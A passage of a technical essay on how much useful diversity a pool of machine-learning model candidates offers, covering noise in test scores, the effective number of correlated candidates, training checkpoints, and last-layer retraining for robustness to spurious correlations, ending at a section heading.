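A developer chooses among candidates by comparing their scores, so the most direct measure of useful diversity is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores on a stress test. Candidates can disagree on many inputs and still have the same score, in which case choosing among them gains nothing on that test.

Part of any spread in scores is luck, because a test contains a limited number of inputs. Jordan's paper, first circulated as *Calibrated Chaos*, argues that luck accounts for most of the spread on in-distribution data. Jordan trained 60,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the best and worst were 1.4 points apart on the 10,000 test images. But when Jordan split those images in half, the top quarter of networks on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Each network's errors were almost independent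 from one image to the next, so the total scores varied like the number of heads in a series of coin flips.

This suggests a way to subtract the noise. For each test input i, the developer finds εᵢ, the share of candidates that get it wrong. If errors on different inputs were independent, the variance of the scores would be (1/N²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). Anything beyond that is evidence of real differences in quality:

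true variance ≈ N ÷ (N − 1) × [observed variance − (1/N²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

For a small pool of K candidates, the observed variance and each εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) also need the usual sample-size correction, K ÷ (K − 1). In Jordan's case, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points and the independent-error value was 0.145, which left a true standard deviation of about 0.033. The method assumes that the test inputs are a random sample, so fifty rewordings of one prompt count as closer to one input than to fifty.

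For binary classifiers, Jordan derives a way to estimate the noise variance without repeated runs. If the procedure is calibrated in the sense described above, the variance is about the error rate divided by 2N, where N is the number of test inputs. A filter with a 10 percent error rate on 1,000 inputs therefore has a noise standard deviation of 0.7 points. Among fifty such filters of equal quality, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 3.2 points, which a developer could easily mistake for a real difference.

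As on ImageNet-Sketch, noise explains only part of the variation on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, two other out-of-distribution test sets. The true standard deviation there across the same 1,000 networks was about 0.18 points, roughly five times the in-distribution figure. Fine-tuning can also be unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize whether two sentences mean the same thing. After subtracting the noise, the standard deviation on the test set fell from 0.80 points to 0.21 for the smaller model, but only from 2.24 to 2.08 for the larger one. Rerunning the fine-tuning and keeping the best result is therefore worthwhile for the larger model, but for the smaller one it mostly selects runs that got lucky on the test set.

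*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports repeated LoRA fine-tuning runs that differed only in the seed. The benchmark had 1,000 questions and a sampling error of 3.4 points, and the spread between runs was about twice that. Independent errors can't produce more variance than ordinary sampling error, so if the two figures are on the same scale, at least three quarters of the variance between runs was real.

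### How many independent candidates a pool is worth

The effective number of candidates expresses how much less information related candidates carry than independent ones. Let n be the size of the pool and ρ the correlation between the scores of two candidates that share, for example, the same pretraining. Then

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each candidate's score has variance σ², the average of k independent scores has variance σ² ÷ k, and the average of n scores with pairwise correlation ρ has variance σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number. This number can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the pool. With a ρ of 0.5, 59 candidates are equivalent to 1.97 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to just under 2.

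In this setting, ρ is the share of the true variance that comes from the stage the candidates share. To estimate it, a developer needs several pretrained models, each fine-tuned several times, because the effect of pretraining is the same in every copy fine-tuned from a single model. D'Amour and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned five pretrained BERT models to make 100 candidates.

Researchers also apply the formula to errors on individual inputs, where ρ measures how often models fail on the same ones. (For two models of equal accuracy, this ρ equals κ.) *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies it to language models that judge which of two responses is better. Ten judges, made from five open models with two prompt styles each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5. Three leading commercial models from different companies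 were more accurate, but their correlation was 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

Fine-tuning the same model with different seeds is a low-compute way to produce candidates. In one of the study's comparisons, two judges made this way had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to the panel raised its effective number of judges by only 0.11.

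The effective number is exact for averages when all candidates have the same variance and the same correlation. For picking the best candidate, it is only a guess. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes equally correlated models by the equation

Z = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

where U is a random part that all the models share and ξ a random part that belongs to each one. If candidates' scores follow this pattern, choosing can exploit only the second part. The best of 59 independent candidates is expected to score 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. With a ρ of 0.5, that falls to 1.6, about as good as the best of 12 independent candidates. The effective number of 2 is far too pessimistic here.

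For behaviors that a candidate either has or lacks, the correlation isn't enough to tell whether candidates really differ. For example, two methods could each produce 59 candidates, where each candidate has a 5 percent chance of showing the desired behavior and the correlation between any two is 0.5.

- In the first, there is an even chance that pretraining settles the behavior for all the candidates at once. Otherwise each fine-tuning run settles it independently. Coverage is 50 percent.
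- In the second, pretraining makes the behavior possible 9.5 percent of the time, and each fine-tuning run then produces it with a probability of 52.5 percent. Coverage is 9.5 percent.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together. When Chen tested 67 language models on competition mathematics, all of them failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations gave 2.1 percent. The gap is based on 17 problems, so its size is uncertain. The equation above requires the correlation between hidden continuous scores, which was 0.78 in Chen's data. Using the correlation between the models' right-or-wrong results instead, which was 0.53, gave a joint failure rate of 0.16 percent, less than a thirtieth of the observed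 rate.

### When a difference is real but doesn't matter

A seed can leave lasting traces in a language model without affecting anything a user would notice. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SeedPrints*, found that even an untrained model slightly favors some tokens, depending on its seed, and that traces of these preferences persist throughout training. The test, described in *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), averages a model's outputs over many inputs, finds the tokens that the model favors most, and checks statistically whether a second model favors the same ones. Seeds can also leave traces in ordinary text. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, could tell which model had written a text even when the models differed only in seed.

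Such tests succeed by adding up weak evidence from many outputs. Suppose one model chooses a certain word over its synonym 50 percent of the time and another model 51 percent. With about 27,000 such choices, an observer could tell the models apart with 95 percent accuracy, yet no developer would prefer one to the other for that reason. Given enough text, a classifier can tell almost any two models apart, so its success is no evidence that choosing between them is worthwhile.

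The fingerprints can still help a developer assemble a pool. Because they survive later training, they can show that two models from different publishers come from the same pretraining run. The developer should not count such models as independent candidates.

### Diversity for averaging and diversity for choosing

Much of the research on diversity concerns ensembles, groups of models whose predictions the developer averages. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, measure an ensemble's diversity as the variance of its members' predicted probabilities, summed over the possible answers. They show that this variance is exactly what averaging gains on the Brier score, an error measure that sums the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the truth:

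error of the averaged prediction = average error of the members − variance

Suppose two candidates give the correct one of two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. Averaging their predictions gives a probability of 0.7 and a score of 0.18. This improves on the average score by 0.08, which equals the variance of the predictions summed over both answers. But a developer who can identify the better candidate and deploys only that one gets a score of 0.02.

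Abe and colleagues tested image classifiers and found that ensembles had no special advantage on unfamiliar data. Many researchers at the time believed they did, because ensemble members disagree more there. An ensemble of four small networks did about as well as one wider network, and both improved on largely the same images. Ensembles' out-of-distribution scores were in line with their in-distribution scores, as they are for single networks. This is a good reason not to use an ensemble for robustness when a larger single model is available. The experiments did not select the best member by stress test, so they aren't evidence against choosing among candidates.

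The opposite mistake is to credit a pool with everything any of its members can do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent and the best single model on 90.5 percent, while at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Voting did poorly partly because models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. To reach 98.4 percent, someone would have to know which model to trust on each question. Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing which model to trust, using 15 other models, and none did clearly better than always using the best one. A developer who deploys one candidate gets only what that candidate can do, so even if the candidates are right about different things, there may be none worth choosing over the rest.

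## Saved checkpoints from a single training run

Developers of large models save checkpoints so that they can restart from the last one after a hardware failure, which is likely in a long run on thousands of GPUs. By the end of the run, they have a collection of older models that required no extra training. Pythia, a family of small open models that includes Pythia-410M, has 154 published checkpoints for each model: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps (a step is one update of the weights), and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

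Not all of the 154 checkpoints from one run are real alternatives to the final model, although keeping them requires only extra storage. The checkpoints at steps 142,000 and 143,000 share more than 99 percent of their training. Developers also usually reduce the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, to a low value by the end of a run, so the last steps change little. Late changes also mattered less than early ones in Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments.

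### One run compared with several

The first careful measurements come from image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 from several random starting points, saved checkpoints along each run, and measured raw disagreement on the test images. Checkpoints from the same run mostly agreed, while final models from different runs disagreed much more. The team also plotted three runs on a map that places models with similar predictions close together, and the runs followed paths that stayed far apart.

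Models from a single run differed less than models from independent runs on very unfamiliar inputs, but the gap was smaller than one might expect. When the CIFAR-10 classifiers labeled photographs of house numbers, the Jensen–Shannon divergence among models from a single run was 0.153, about 40 percent of the 0.384 among models from independent runs.

A developer could also try to make extra candidates by disturbing the weights of a finished model. Fort and colleagues tested four ways of sampling around one solution:

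- moving the weights some distance in a random direction
- switching off randomly chosen units, a technique called dropout
- drawing each weight at random from a bell curve fitted to its recent values in training
- doing the same while preserving the main ways in which the weights had moved together

On the house numbers, random directions gave a divergence of 0.155, about the same as checkpoints. The bell-curve methods gave 0.034 when they treated each weight separately and 0.087 when they accounted for how weights moved together. On ordinary test images, all four methods could produce more disagreement only by losing accuracy, and independent runs gave a better combination of the two. This advantage grew with harder datasets and more powerful networks, which is discouraging for using these methods on large models.

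The usual explanation is that models from one run end up in the same basin, a region of weight space where the loss does not rise along the straight line between any two models. The loss does rise along the line between models from independent runs. Models in different basins can make different mistakes even when their losses are equal.

### Snapshot ensembles

Two years earlier, Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, had found a way to make a single run visit several basins. They divided the run into cycles and set the learning rate α by the formula

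α = (α₀ ÷ 2) × (cos(π × s ÷ L) + 1)

where α₀ is the highest learning rate, L the number of steps in a cycle and s the number of steps since the cycle began. The rate starts at α₀, falls almost to zero, and jumps back up when the next cycle begins. The jump knocks the model out of its basin, and the falling rate lets it settle again, often somewhere else. The developer saves a checkpoint, or snapshot, at the end of each cycle and averages the snapshots' predictions. In one typical setup, a run of 300 passes through the data became six cycles of 50.

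To check whether the basins differed, Huang and colleagues measured the test error along the straight line from each snapshot to the final model. With the cyclic schedule, most snapshots appeared to lie in a different basin from the final model, and all were about as accurate as it was. With an ordinary schedule, the last two of the five earlier snapshots were in the final model's basin, and the first three had much higher error.

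On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, averaging the snapshots of the largest network gave an error rate of 17.4 percent, compared with 19.3 percent for a single ordinary network. Averaging snapshots from an ordinary schedule gave no improvement. In a test with a smaller network, the method did about as well as averaging two independently trained models, using only the compute needed to train one.

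Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, turned this kind of comparison into a general measure, the deep ensemble equivalent. It is the number of independently trained networks that would do as well, when averaged, as a given cheap ensemble:

DEE(k) = the smallest l for which S_independent(l) ≥ S_cheap(k)

Here k is the number of models in the cheap ensemble, and S is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, after a correction for general over- or underconfidence. Interpolating between whole numbers of networks allows fractional results. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the scores were:

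| Models averaged | Snapshot ensemble | Fast geometric ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

Fast geometric ensembling trains a network normally, then collects snapshots in very short cycles. Of the methods tested, it produces the set of models most like a pool of late checkpoints. Fifty of its models together performed as well as one and a half independent networks.

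The snapshot ensembles did better, but they still required extra training. Each ImageNet cycle took 45 passes through the data, half the length of the ordinary run in Huang's experiments. Fifty snapshots therefore used as much compute as about 25 ordinary runs, but performed as well as an ensemble of four ordinary networks. Ashukha and colleagues suspected that the cycle settings were poorly chosen for ImageNet. On the two CIFAR datasets, a hundred snapshots matched between 6 and 34 independent networks in seven of eight cases. In the eighth, they matched a hundred, possibly because the independent networks needed more training. On average, the snapshot-based methods needed a fifth to a half as much training on CIFAR as independent networks with the same score.

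All these numbers come from averaging on familiar images, so they are only a rough guide for a developer choosing one model for unfamiliar inputs. The cycles also have to be long enough. When Huang's team divided the ordinary ImageNet run into three cycles, averaging the snapshots gave almost no gain over a single model, probably because 30 passes were too few for such a large dataset. A language model usually sees most of its pretraining text only a few times, so dividing its pretraining run into complete cycles could substantially hurt the model's performance.

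*q0* (2026) revives the idea for language models trained on scarce data that the developer repeats many times. The model in each cycle learns partly from the previous cycle's model, and the final ensemble includes every snapshot. The method also uses more than one training trajectory, on the grounds that checkpoints from a single run stay in one mode (roughly, one basin) and cannot match the diversity of independent runs.

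### How far apart language model checkpoints are

The best measurements of the distance between ordinary language model checkpoints come from Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They took 10,000 passages from the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, and recorded the log-probability that each model assigned to each passage. A model's 10,000 log-probabilities serve as its coordinates. Once the averages over passages and over models are subtracted, the squared distance between two models is approximately proportional to the KL divergence between them. The results are in bits per byte of text, and for comparison, the passages carry about 0.71 bits of information per byte.

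| Models compared | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early in training | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Final Pythia-410M models with different seeds | about 0.1 |
| Final Pythia models of different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| A model and its fine-tuned version, 66 public pairs | 0.40 (median) |

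Neighboring checkpoints from late in one run differ about a tenth to a half as much as two models trained with different seeds. The models with different seeds come from PolyPythias, a published set of repeated Pythia runs.

Choosing checkpoints that are further apart helps surprisingly little. From step 120,000 to step 130,000, the squared distance between the weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps between two checkpoints. KL divergence grew much more slowly:

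KL divergence ∝ (number of steps)^c, with c ≈ 0.2

For Pythia-410M, the exponent c was 0.15, so a tenfold increase in steps multiplies the divergence by only 1.4. Its checkpoints at steps 100,000 and 101,000 differed by 0.023. If the same exponent applied there, two checkpoints 10,000 steps apart would differ by about 0.03, less than a third of the 0.11 between runs with different seeds. The weights keep changing, but many different sets of weights produce nearly the same outputs.

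The exponent was higher for larger models and reached 0.33 for the largest, which has 6.9 billion weights. At that value, a tenfold increase in steps roughly doubles the divergence. Late checkpoints of a frontier model might therefore differ more than these figures suggest, although one family of small models is weak evidence for this. The passages also resemble the training data, and averaging could hide rare but important differences in behavior.

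### Distance from a parent and diversity among siblings

The median gap of 0.40 between a model and its fine-tuned version is several times the gap between seeds, but it measures only how far each fine-tuned model moved from its parent. A pool's variety depends on how far its models are from one another, and models fine-tuned from the same parent could all have moved the same way. The figure therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning one model repeatedly would produce a more varied pool than pretraining it repeatedly.

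The coordinates make this easy to calculate. Suppose two fine-tuned siblings each have a divergence of d from their parent, and let s be the cosine similarity of their movements, which is 1 if they moved in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. Then

divergence between siblings ≈ 2d × (1 − s)

If d is 0.40, siblings with unrelated directions are 0.80 apart. At the same d, siblings with an s of 0.98 are only 0.016 apart, about as close as two neighboring checkpoints late in a Pythia run.

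Kishino and colleagues did find a similarity that high, but for quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory, and not for fine-tuning. Rounding to 8 bits moved models by a median of 0.44, slightly more than fine-tuning did, but among eight models of the Llama 2 family, the movements had an average cosine similarity of 0.98. Quantizing every candidate in such a pool would therefore move them all a long way and add almost no variety. The 66 fine-tuned pairs don't show how much siblings differ when only the fine-tuning seed changes, because the pairs come from many developers with different data and purposes.

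### Why an early checkpoint might be worth keeping

The case for using checkpoints is stronger for early ones than for late ones, because early checkpoints may differ in kind from the final model. A network may first learn a simple rule that fits most of the training examples and later replace it with one that fits the rest too. For example, a filter for harmful requests might at first flag words such as "poison" and only later learn to judge the person's intent. The early version would flag a question about a dog that has eaten rat poison, but the later one would let it through.

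Independent seeds might not supply this variety. If fifty runs all pass through the first rule and end with the second, all fifty final models follow the second, and only early checkpoints follow the first. The developer would prefer the later rule here, but later checkpoints can also be worse. A fine-tuning run might teach the intended skill first and unwanted behavior afterwards, which is why early stopping is a possible remedy for emergent misalignment.

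It is unclear how often large language models go through such stages in a way that a developer could use. Huang's early snapshots with the ordinary schedule varied more in their predictions than the late ones, but their high error rates could account for much of that. *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics* (2026) reports that checkpoints from different points in one run, including late ones, can be distinct solutions with similar loss. Its networks plan short tours, and for each new problem the method can keep the shortest tour that any checkpoint produces. This works because the length of a tour is easy to measure, but a chatbot's honesty is harder to score on each new question.

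Even a clear difference between checkpoints may be temporary. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), scores on the grammar test BLiMP varied more among the checkpoints of a single run than between the training methods being compared, which differed by only a few points. The study therefore averages over many checkpoints before drawing conclusions. Testing the neighboring checkpoints too is a sensible precaution for a developer choosing a candidate. A behavior that appears at one checkpoint and is gone 1,000 steps later is more likely to be a fluctuation than a rule the model has learned, and it may not survive post-training.

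### Choosing a checkpoint during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning also leaves a series of checkpoints, and developers routinely select among them. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied how much a developer gains by doing so. They examined 75 runs of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The runs covered mathematics and common-sense questions, used models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps. Most produced 10 or 11 checkpoints, and some produced 31. In the median run, the best and worst checkpoints differed in accuracy by 3.5 points, which seems to leave considerable room for selection to improve results.

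The team compared three ways of using held-out validation questions to choose a checkpoint, then scored the chosen checkpoints on separate test questions. The first method picks the checkpoint that answers the most validation questions correctly. The second doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It picks the checkpoint that most often gives the most common answer among all the checkpoints. The third picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss on the example answers.

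In 60 of the mathematics runs, raising the number of validation examples from 32 to a little over 300 improved the first two methods by about 0.3 points. With all the examples, the gains over simply keeping the final checkpoint were:

| Method of choosing | Gain over the final checkpoint (points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Most correct answers | +0.01 | −0.33 to +0.35 |
| Most agreement with the other checkpoints | +0.15 | −0.08 to +0.37 |
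| Lowest loss | −0.70 | −1.37 to −0.09 |

Choosing a checkpoint by loss gave worse results than using the final checkpoint. The other two methods scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than choosing by loss, but neither clearly beat the final checkpoint.

Using more validation questions did not change this. The team trained 12 new models on common-sense questions and used 1,024 validation questions for each. Choosing checkpoints by correct answers scored 0.87 points higher than it did with 32 questions, but only 0.09 points higher than the final checkpoint, with an interval that included zero. In a further test on 12 of the mathematics runs, also with 1,024 questions, the gain was 0.35 points, with an interval from −0.36 to +1.34.

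Luck explains why the 3.5-point spread was hard to exploit. Chang and colleagues selected the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half of the test questions. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other. Jordan had found the same pattern among image classifiers that differed only in random seed.

These tests measured the skills the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so the final checkpoint is strong on them. A stress test might reveal larger and more lasting differences between checkpoints. Developers who use one should still choose a checkpoint using one set of prompts, confirm the result on another, and include the final checkpoint in the comparison.

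### The price of going back

Returning to an early pretraining checkpoint gives up capability. One estimate of the loss uses Epoch AI's figure that better methods and data cut the compute needed for an equally capable model to about a third each year. A checkpoint from a third of the way through pretraining has used a third of the compute, so deploying it would lose roughly a year of such progress. Going back to the halfway point would lose between seven and eight months, and to the 90 percent point about five weeks.

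The real loss is probably larger, partly because the learning rate is still fairly high in the middle of a run. Huang's team noted that a network's error often falls sharply only once the rate comes down. To judge a mid-run checkpoint fairly, a developer should first give it a cooldown, a short period of extra training in which the rate falls to a low value. The cooldown takes compute and could also change the behavior that made the checkpoint interesting.

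Choosing an earlier checkpoint sacrifices less capability in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Going back a few hundred steps in fine-tuning loses some of the new skill but keeps everything from pretraining. A developer might gladly accept two points less accuracy in exchange for a large drop in harmful behavior. The tradeoff is worse during pretraining, because the checkpoints that lose little capability are also the ones most similar to the final model.

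A developer can avoid the loss of capability by returning to an early checkpoint and training it to the end again with the data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how different such branches become. They trained small models that predict text one byte at a time, split off new branches at several points, and compared the finished branches with fully independent runs. Their measure of diversity, the spread, is the average KL divergence between the models' pooled prediction and their individual ones. If b is the amount of training before the split and T the total, then

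share of the spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (b ÷ T)^0.445

Branches that split off a tenth of the way through training have about 31 percent less spread than independent runs. Splitting halfway loses 63 percent of the spread, and splitting with a tenth of the run left loses 82 percent, although the last figure is an extrapolation. The formula behind these figures comes from one family of small models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that the public model families with several seeds lack clean checkpoints after a cooldown, which makes it hard to study how their spread changes during training.

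If the formula held for a large model, late branches would be worthwhile only when little compute was available. Suppose that the variance of stress-test scores shrinks by the same share as the spread. Repeating the last tenth of a run takes a tenth of the compute of a new run, so the compute for two full runs is enough for one run and ten branches. The best of those 11 candidates would be expected to score 0.68 standard deviations above the mean, using the standard deviation among independent runs, compared with 0.56 for the better of two independent runs. With enough compute for four runs, the best of four independent runs would be expected to score 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.88 for the best of 31 candidates from one run and 30 branches.

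## Retraining only the final layer

Retraining only the final layer is a much cheaper source of candidates than branching off from a late checkpoint.

In a classifier, the layers before the last one turn an input x into a list of numbers, φ(x), called features. The final layer, or head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w·φ(x) + b = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + b

A positive score means one answer and a negative score the other. The developer freezes φ, computes each training example's features once, and fits w and b to those features by logistic regression, a standard statistical method that needs very little computation.

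Logistic regression with the usual penalty on squared weights has exactly one best solution for a given set of examples, so retraining the final layer with a new seed produces the same head. To get a different head, the developer has to change the examples, how much each one counts, or the objective.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed how much a new head can change. In one of their tests, Waterbirds, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training data, 95 percent of the birds are on the matching background, so a model can classify most of them by the background alone. Researchers call the background a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do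 with the right answer. Bird type and background define four groups, and the smallest has only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures.

The method, deep feature reweighting, has four steps:

1. Train the whole network on all the training data in the ordinary way.
2. Build a balanced set from separate validation data. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
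3. Compute the features of the balanced set, discard the old head and fit a new one by logistic regression. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets many of them to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with ten random balanced sets and average the ten heads' weights.

The table shows percent accuracy before and after retraining the final layer. The worst group is the one on which the model is least accurate. Overall accuracy is the average across groups, weighted by each group's share of the training data.

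| Dataset and task | Shortcut | Worst group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | negation words | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments: toxic comment or not | mention of a social group | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

These results are close to those of Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network and requires a group label for every training example. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.4 percent on Waterbirds and 88.9 percent on CelebA.

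A new head can help this much only if the network has already learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird was on its matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent on ordinary test pictures but 94 percent when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5 percent. The first network could therefore recognize birds almost as well as the second, but its head gave too much weight to the background.

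Those networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have supplied the bird features. The team found a similar pattern without pretraining, using pictures that joined a handwritten digit to an item of clothing. Both halves predicted the label perfectly in training, and the network relied entirely on the digit, scoring 0 percent on the worst group. A new final layer could still identify the clothing from the network's features with high accuracy.

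### A medical test with mixed results

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tests the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases showed a colored patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. The team pasted patches into some malignant validation and test pictures to create the missing group.

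| Group | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The new head detects many more cancers, but part of the gain comes from classifying more pictures as malignant. Among pictures without a patch, average accuracy across the two classes rose only from 79.3 to 81.8 percent. The shift toward malignant predictions is expected, because the original training data had more than seven benign pictures for each malignant one, while the balanced set had equal numbers.

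The new head still seems to use the patch. It is more accurate on pictures with a patch than on those without, for both benign and malignant lesions. One possible reason is that it distinguishes pasted patches from real ones. Le and colleagues suggest another, based on maps of what individual features respond to. Some features responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch, so the new head could keep the lesion features and drop the patch features. But others responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, and the new head kept some of these. The team warns that such maps may be inaccurate and that the result may not hold for other datasets.

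### Where the improvement comes from

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated earlier reports that a new head helps even when its data are as unbalanced as the original training data. They varied the small groups from 5 to 100 percent of the size of the large ones, separately for the network's data and the new head's. The new head was clearly better than ordinary training only when its data were better balanced than the network's, and it was worse when they were less balanced. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the worst-group accuracy of a new head had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a whole network trained on data with the same balance. So retraining the head has little benefit of its own, but it takes very little compute and makes good use of a small, well-balanced dataset.

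The scale of the features matters too. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that logistic regression favors features that vary a lot. If λₖ is the variance of the features in direction k, and vₖ measures how strongly that direction affects the score, the usual penalty on the weights equals

Σ vₖ² ÷ λₖ

A direction with a variance of 25 can therefore affect the score as much as one with a variance of 1 while incurring only a twenty-fifth of the penalty. If the shortcut has the higher variance, the head will tend to use it. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the features and removing their correlations, so that every direction has a variance of 1. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points without group labels. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, perhaps because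 negation words are not a high-variance feature in that dataset.

### Turning one network into a pool of heads

The ten heads in deep feature reweighting are a small pool of candidates. Averaging their weights is the same as averaging their scores, so a developer who wants to choose among them would need to keep them separate. They may not differ much, because they are all fitted to the same kind of balanced data. Across five repeats of the procedure, the averaged head's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA, though single heads would vary more.

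The results of Hill and colleagues suggest that changing the balance would produce more variety than redrawing the examples. One way to do this without group labels is automatic feature reweighting, which gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

exp(−γp)

where p is the probability that the original network gave to the correct answer. (A further factor balances the classes.) When γ is 0, all examples in a class count equally. When γ is 4, an example with a p of 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with a p of 0.9. Fitting heads at several values of γ, with and without whitening, would give a pool that ranges from heavy to light reliance on whatever the original network found easiest. The developer would still need a stress test to choose among them.

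### Training heads to disagree

None of these methods works well when the shortcut predicts the correct label for every labeled example, because there is no minority group to give more weight to. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A head that uses the animal and a head that uses the background fit the labels equally well. Unlabeled photographs can distinguish the two heads if some show cows on sand, because the heads' predictions differ on those photographs.

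Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, built a method called DivDis on this idea. It trains several heads, f₁, f₂ and so on, on one shared network, and minimizes

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ)

- L(fᵢ) is the ordinary loss of head i on the labeled data, so every head must fit them.
- I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabeled data, which measures how well one head's answer predicts the other's.
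- R(fᵢ) is the KL divergence of the head's overall mix of answers from an expected mix. It stops a head from giving the same answer to every unlabeled input.

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two terms.

Suppose the unlabeled photographs contain equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and background. The animal head's answer then doesn't help predict the background head's, so their mutual information is 0. Two identical heads have a mutual information of ln 2, or about 0.69. So do two heads that always give opposite answers, which is sensible because both could be using the same feature.

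To choose a head, the developer labels the inputs on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels, and in one experiment a single label was enough. Testing heads this way takes much less work than scoring every candidate on a large random sample.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train whole models one after another. The first is trained normally. The second must fit the same labels while keeping the following term small on unlabeled data:

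−ln(p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0))

Here p₁(0) is the first model's probability for answer 0, and so on. The term is smallest when the models give confident, opposite answers.

The two methods therefore suit different unlabeled data, as Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. In a simple case with linear classifiers, they proved that the second model of Agree to Disagree learns the right rule if the shortcut is wrong on every unlabeled input. With the DivDis penalty, applied to models trained in sequence, the second model learns the right rule if the shortcut is wrong on half of those inputs. In experiments on images, accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the share of unlabeled inputs on which the shortcut was wrong moved away from the share that suited the method. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't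 easily tell what that share is.

The method in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) needs no unlabeled data. For each training example, it computes the gradient of each classifier's score with respect to the features and penalizes pairs of classifiers whose gradients point the same way. For a linear head, the gradient is its weight vector w, so the penalty for a pair is the dot product wᵢ·wⱼ. A low penalty is a weak guarantee that two heads behave differently. If two features are exact duplicates, one head can use only the first and another only the second, so that the penalty is zero even though their outputs are identical.

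### Disagreement compared with reseeding

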